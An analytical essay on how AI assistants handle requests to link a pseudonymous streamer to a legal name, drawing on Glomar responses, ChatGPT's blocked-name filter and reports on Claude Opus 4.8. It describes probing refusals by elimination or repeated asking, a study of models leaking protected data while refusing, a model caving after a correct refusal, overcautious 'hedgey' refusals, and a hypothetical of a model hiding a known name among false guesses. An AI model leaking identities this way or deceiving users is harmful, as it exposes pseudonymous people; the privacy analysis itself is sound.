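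The best argument for judgement is that a firm rule protects swindlers as well as frightened bloggers. It would also protect a judge who secretly posts abuse about people in her own courtroom. Anthropic holds that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and that's true in cases like the judge's. An assistant using judgement can consider both the user's purpose and the source of the name, but the purpose is less reliable. The assistant can often examine the source, but it usually has only the user's word for the purpose. It should therefore count a bad purpose against a request but give very little weight to one that sounds good.

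Under a source-reliability rule, the assistant repeats whatever reliable public sources state. This leaves the decision to name someone to people who have investigated the matter and can be sued for getting it wrong. Users can also verify the answer, which fits OpenAI's request that its assistant cite sources for personal data where possible. The rule also lets the assistant discuss front-page stories, which it would be strange to prevent. Its main weakness is that a newspaper publishes a name for a particular story, and the assistant would repeat it to people with no interest in that story.

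These approaches give different results for a victim of harassment, a cautious buyer and a curious fan.

A woman who receives threats every night from a pseudonymous account may ask an assistant who runs it. An assistant using its judgement would tend to help her, because she has done nothing wrong and the platform may be ignoring her. However, a violent man looking for a former partner who now blogs under a pseudonym could tell the same story. Even if the woman is telling the truth, the assistant may name the wrong person, and she could then accuse a stranger while the threats continue. A source-reliability rule would seldom help, since newspapers rarely investigate such accounts. The assistant can instead help her go to the police or the courts, which can get a name from account records.

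The buyer is about to send a £400 deposit to a pseudonymous potter and mainly needs to know whether the pots will arrive. An assistant following the firm rule can check reviews, refund terms and how long the shop has been trading. If the potter's own website gives a legal name, the assistant can report that too, because the potter has acknowledged the link.

But suppose a newspaper has reported that the potter was convicted of fraud under another name. The buyer needs to know this, but an assistant following the firm rule would withhold it. An assistant that used judgement or followed the source-reliability rule would give a better answer. A developer who prefers the firm rule should therefore let the assistant report a link, attributed to the newspaper, when the buyer needs the link as a warning. The assistant could often describe the conviction without giving the name.

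The fan has no purpose beyond curiosity. Judging the request by purpose alone would favor answering, since curiosity is harmless. But the fan may post the name, and anyone can claim to be a fan. The source-reliability rule also works badly here, because it would let an assistant give Dahl's legal name to every curious viewer because 404 Media printed it. OpenAI's condition about likely harm would prevent this, and so would the firm rule if it treated her agreement with 404 Media as covering only that story. The assistant can still tell the fan where to find her films.

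## What an assistant reveals when it refuses to confirm a name

An assistant can obey a rule against linking Tidewren to her legal name and still give the name away. Suppose a fan has a list of ten schoolteachers, one of whom is Tidewren, and asks the assistant whether each one is her. If the assistant says no to nine of the names but answers the other by saying that it doesn't discuss private people's identities, the fan can tell which one is Tidewren.

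Government agencies face the same problem when someone asks whether they have records of a secret operation. American agencies famously answer that they can neither confirm nor deny having them.

### The Glomar answer

In March 1975 several news organizations reported that the Hughes Glomar Explorer, supposedly a private research ship, belonged to the US government and had a secret mission. Other stories described the CIA's efforts to keep the press quiet about it. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for its records of those efforts. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny any involvement, and that even the existence of such records was secret. According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*, admitting to having the records would have revealed the agency's connection to the ship. Lawyers still call this kind of reply a "Glomar response".

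In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit compared the CIA's refusal to say whether it had records to withholding a document that said either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not". The refusal protects the secret only if the CIA would refuse in both cases. If it said "no records" whenever it had none, everyone would understand a refusal as a yes. It therefore has to refuse some people whose questions have a harmless answer.

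In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit accepted that such a refusal might sometimes be lawful, but it didn't approve the CIA's. It sent the case back because the trial judge had relied on secret statements without first making the agency explain itself in public, in as much detail as it could. According to the D.C. Circuit's later ruling in the same case, the new Carter administration abandoned the position and acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977. Even before the 1976 ruling, the government's own filings in a Los Angeles tax case had revealed its involvement with the ship, and a refusal is of little use if the same organization answers the question somewhere else.

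American courts also distinguish between an official acknowledgement and a widely reported story. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) compares two cases. The CIA had to respond to a request about drone strikes because it had acknowledged having relevant documents. The National Security Agency could keep refusing to discuss a partnership with Google, despite widespread news reports of one. This distinction resembles the one between a persona's acknowledged link to a legal name and an open secret. For a persona, though, only the performer, not an assistant, can make the acknowledgement that counts.

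The ACLU objects that Glomar responses tempt agencies to hide things, since an agency can defeat a request without justifying the secrecy of any particular document. An assistant could abuse such responses too, by refusing to discuss anything about a persona. The remedy in Phillippi's case carries over reasonably well. An assistant can explain that it treats right and wrong guesses alike, and why, without revealing whether the user's guess is right.

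### How much one refusal reveals

Suppose a user has seen a name on a fan wiki and thinks there is a 20% chance it is Tidewren's. The assistant refuses to comment 95% of the time when a name is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. Otherwise it says the name is wrong.

Imagine 1,000 proposed names of this kind, of which 200 are right and 800 are wrong. The assistant refuses to comment on 190 of the right names and 80 of the wrong ones. Of the 270 refusals, 190 concern a right name, so a refusal raises the user's estimate from 20% to about 70%:

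P(right | refusal) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.19 / 0.27 ≈ 70%

If the assistant refused 95% of the time for wrong names as well, the estimate would stay at 20%. A refusal is informative only when the refusal rates for correct and wrong names differ, so an assistant can refuse very often without revealing anything.

A refusal also carries no information if the model can't link Tidewren to her real name, because it then can't treat that name differently from any other. The user usually can't tell whether the model can link them. The table adds a case with a 50% chance that it can, and assumes that a model that can't refuses 10% of the time, whatever the name.

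| Situation | Refuses a right name | Refuses a wrong name | Chance the name is right after a refusal | Chance after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the link | 95% | 10% | 70% | 1% |
| Even chance that it knows | 52.5% | 10% | 57% | 12% |
| The model doesn't know | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| The model refuses all names alike | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

The user can learn much more from a list. Suppose exactly one of the fan's ten schoolteachers is Tidewren, and he considers them equally likely at the start. If the assistant knows the link, its answers are independent, and it refuses to confirm only one name, there is a 95% chance that this person is Tidewren.

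These figures hold only if the model's information is correct. If several wikis gave the wrong name for Tidewren, a model that picked it up from them may treat it as private information and refuse to discuss it. The refusal shows only that the two names appeared together in the model's sources, but the user will probably take it as confirmation. The woman he now believes to be Tidewren may never have streamed, and the refusal has made the rumour about her more convincing.

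The wording of a refusal can do even more damage than the pattern. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models had protected information in front of them and received requests designed to extract it. They revealed it in 52 of 895 trials. In 27 of those, the model quoted the information while refusing the request. An assistant that has found Tidewren's legal name in a search could do the same by writing "I can't confirm that Tidewren is" followed by the name.

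Anthropic reports a milder version of this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In tests on subjects such as tracking and surveillance, the model explained its refusals at length and sometimes disclosed more than it needed to. In response, Anthropic strengthened its instructions for the model to be concise on claude.ai. Short refusals are safer when a user asks the model to confirm a name, because each added reason may differ depending on whether the name is right.

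### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users found that it couldn't say "David Mayer". It produced an error message instead and ended the chat. People began trying other names, and 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same result for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor.

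According to Ars Technica, the cause was a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's reply before it reached the user. The filter consistently blocked listed names and no others, so one attempt showed whether a name was on the list. Users could also test theories about why names were listed. Ars Technica tried a man who had sued OpenAI for defamation and several authors cited in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against the company. None of their names stopped the chat, so a general block on OpenAI's legal opponents or their witnesses was unlikely.

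OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and the company soon removed the block. Mind Matters, quoting TechCrunch, describes it as an internal privacy tool and reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI didn't answer Ars Technica's questions about the other names.

Ars Technica's explanation is that OpenAI was preventing ChatGPT from repeating false claims. ChatGPT had said that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, but he said that he hadn't sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. The explanation is convincing for Hood and plausible for Turley, but there is less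 evidence for the other names.

The filter also led users to suspect someone who had nothing to do with it. They decided that David Mayer must be David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, and that he had asked OpenAI to remove him. He told The Guardian that he had never had any contact with the company. ZME Science points out that ChatGPT would freely discuss "David de Rothschild", which should have made people doubt the theory.

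A filter like this would be a poor way to protect Tidewren. If OpenAI blocked her legal name everywhere, a fan could type in the names of his ten schoolteachers and see which one ended the chat. The block would also cause problems for everyone else with that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who couldn't get help sorting a class list because a pupil was called David Mayer. Blocking the name only when it appears in the same chat as "Tidewren" would spare her namesakes, but it would confirm the link with near certainty.

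Users could also tell something was wrong by comparing versions of the product, because the blocked names worked normally through OpenAI's API. The tax case exposed the US government in much the same way. A developer that wants a refusal to reveal nothing has to make it consistent across the app, the API and any search tool.

### Why Claude Opus 4.8 stopped naming authors

ChatGPT's error messages came from a filter outside the model. Outsiders could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, was refusing to share a name or didn't have one. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had identified Kelsey Piper and Stevens from their unpublished writing. In similar tests, Opus 4.8 often declined to guess, and it never identified Stevens.

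Other results were less consistent. One writer spent four turns persuading Opus 4.8 to guess who had written a piece, and the right name was not among its first 20 guesses. Given the same prompt, Opus 4.7 named the writer without objecting. But Opus 4.8 had earlier identified the same writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post, even without its most obvious clues. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a round-up of reactions to the model, another user says it could identify authors from "shockingly short snippets".

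One explanation is that Anthropic trained the model not to identify people. This fits the extra refusals and the system card's finding that Opus 4.8 was more willing than Opus 4.7 to question the premise of requests involving surveillance, and that it judged requests more by their potential for harm than by the user's stated reason. But a model that had learned only to refuse would presumably keep refusing, or give the right name once someone had persuaded it to answer. To explain the 20 wrong names, the model would have to know the author and hide the name among false guesses. That would be deception, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to be honest.

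Alternatively, Opus 4.8 may have lost some of the ability. Developers adjust a model's behaviour after its main training, and these adjustments can unintentionally weaken other skills. This would explain why persuasion didn't help. But if the reported successes are real, the model can't have lost the ability completely.

The refusals may also have come from a general effort to stop the model from making things up. Anthropic trains Claude to answer when it is confident and to decline when it isn't. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of wrong answers among six Claude models on four tests of factual knowledge, mainly because it abstained more. Naming the author of an unsigned text is usually an uncertain guess, so a more cautious model would decline more often even without a rule about privacy. Piper suspected that efforts to make the model confabulate less had made it more defensive and "hedgey"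 in general.

General caution, along with some lost ability or ordinary variation between chats, seems to explain the reports best. Opus 4.7 hadn't been consistent either. This judgement rests on a handful of informal tests, mostly by people checking their own writing, and none of these accounts includes an explanation from Anthropic. The change didn't last. Desai and colleagues found that later models, including Opus 5.5, named many authors and rarely refused, so a lasting company policy against naming authors is unlikely.

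Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by running the same texts through the "helpful only" version of Opus 4.8, which its system card mentions and which has no safeguards. If that version named authors whom the released one wouldn't, the released version probably has the ability but suppresses it. If both failed, the ability is probably gone. Outsiders could run a similar test on some open-weight models by comparing the finished assistant with its base model.

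This uncertainty helps Tidewren because a stalker who can't distinguish refusal from ignorance learns little from either. It also hurts her, because if she pastes in a draft to find out whether the model recognizes her style, she learns almost nothing from a refusal about whether another user would get her name with a more persuasive prompt. Visible reasoning can remove the uncertainty. In tests of a later model, Claude Fable 5, one user who asked about himself by name said the reasoning sometimes showed that the model could identify him, even though it refused to do so in its answer.

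### Three ways to answer

An assistant that wants to protect Tidewren without confirming or denying a name could refuse every time or describe the public evidence in the same terms every time. Many assistants, however, would more naturally deny the wrong names and refuse to answer when given the right one.

| Policy | What leaks | Honesty | Effect on an innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform refusal | Nothing, if it covers right and wrong names equally | Honest, if the assistant doesn't pretend to be ignorant | Leaves her under suspicion |
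| Uniform statement about the public evidence | What reliable public sources already show | Honest, if the description is accurate | Shows that the accusation lacks support, without clearing her |
| Selective denial | The right name, by elimination | Each denial may be true | Clears her, at Tidewren's expense |

Selective denial is tempting because each answer seems considerate on its own. A woman wrongly suspected of being Tidewren gets a clear no, and the assistant doesn't state the real name. A model might also do this if its developer told it only to protect private details, as OpenAI does, because a wrong name isn't a detail of Tidewren's life. The assistant could avoid revealing the right name through its refusal by denying that name too, but then it would be lying, and once users found out, its denials wouldn't clear anybody.

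Uniform refusal is simple, but it has to hold when a user keeps asking. Anthropic found a few conversations about influence operations in which Opus 4.8 refused correctly, then apologized for being too cautious and helped. If an assistant gives in more readily when a name is wrong, a user can find out whether a guess is right by asking repeatedly. The assistant can still say that Tidewren isn't Napoleon, because that rules out no real candidate.

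Giving the same answer to every guess is more useful. The assistant could say that Tidewren has never published her legal name, that no reliable outlet has reported one, and that it doesn't confirm or rule out names people suggest. All of this is true whether the user's guess is right or wrong. The safest way to keep the answer uniform is to write it without looking up the proposed name, so that it can't reveal anything about that name.

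An assistant that refuses to confirm a name can still hint at it through small differences in wording. Suppose a user suggests several legal names for the person behind the pseudonym Tidewren. The assistant searches, then says "I found nothing" about a wrong name but "I found only unreliable sources" about a name that leaked from a payment company. Both statements are accurate, but together they show the user which name to pursue. If Tidewren later acknowledges her name, the assistant's answer should change.

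### Clearing someone who isn't Tidewren

The best argument against giving every name the same response is that a plain denial would help people who have been wrongly named. Suppose parents send a headteacher a forum post claiming that a woman on his staff is Tidewren, and he asks an assistant whether it's true. She has already denied it, but people wrongly named as Satoshi Nakamoto have found that their own denials achieve little. If the assistant knows that Tidewren is someone else, saying only that it doesn't comment on names seems cruel.

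But the assistant rarely knows that the teacher does not run the channel. It may have failed to connect the two, and a confident "no" would then be a guess. If it does know, that is because it has the real name. Users could then find Tidewren by elimination if the assistant reliably denied every wrong name.

The assistant can clear the teacher more safely with evidence that anyone can check. If a recording shows her speaking at a council meeting while Tidewren was streaming live, the assistant can point this out without drawing on private knowledge of who Tidewren is. It can also repeat the High Court's finding that Craig Wright is not Satoshi, because the ruling is public.

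Clearing a name only when the assistant finds a genuine alibi still reveals a little, because it will never find one for the real Tidewren. Suppose it can find one for 30% of wrong names. When it finds none, a user who thought a name was 20% likely to be right should raise that estimate to about 26% (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70)). That is far less than the 70% produced by a selective refusal, and it seems acceptable in exchange for clearing some innocent people.

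Ruling someone out reveals more when there are few suspects. If a bakery owner knows that the pseudonymous Crumbhorn is one of his six employees, public alibis for five of them would identify the sixth. The assistant can assess an alibi that an accused employee offers, but it shouldn't check each employee for the owner.

The headteacher may not need to know who Tidewren is. He has to decide whether an anonymous forum post justifies questioning or disciplining a member of staff. The assistant can tell him that the post offers no evidence, and that streaming puzzle games in the evening isn't misconduct. That advice is sound whether or not the teacher is Tidewren, and it helps her if the post is wrong.
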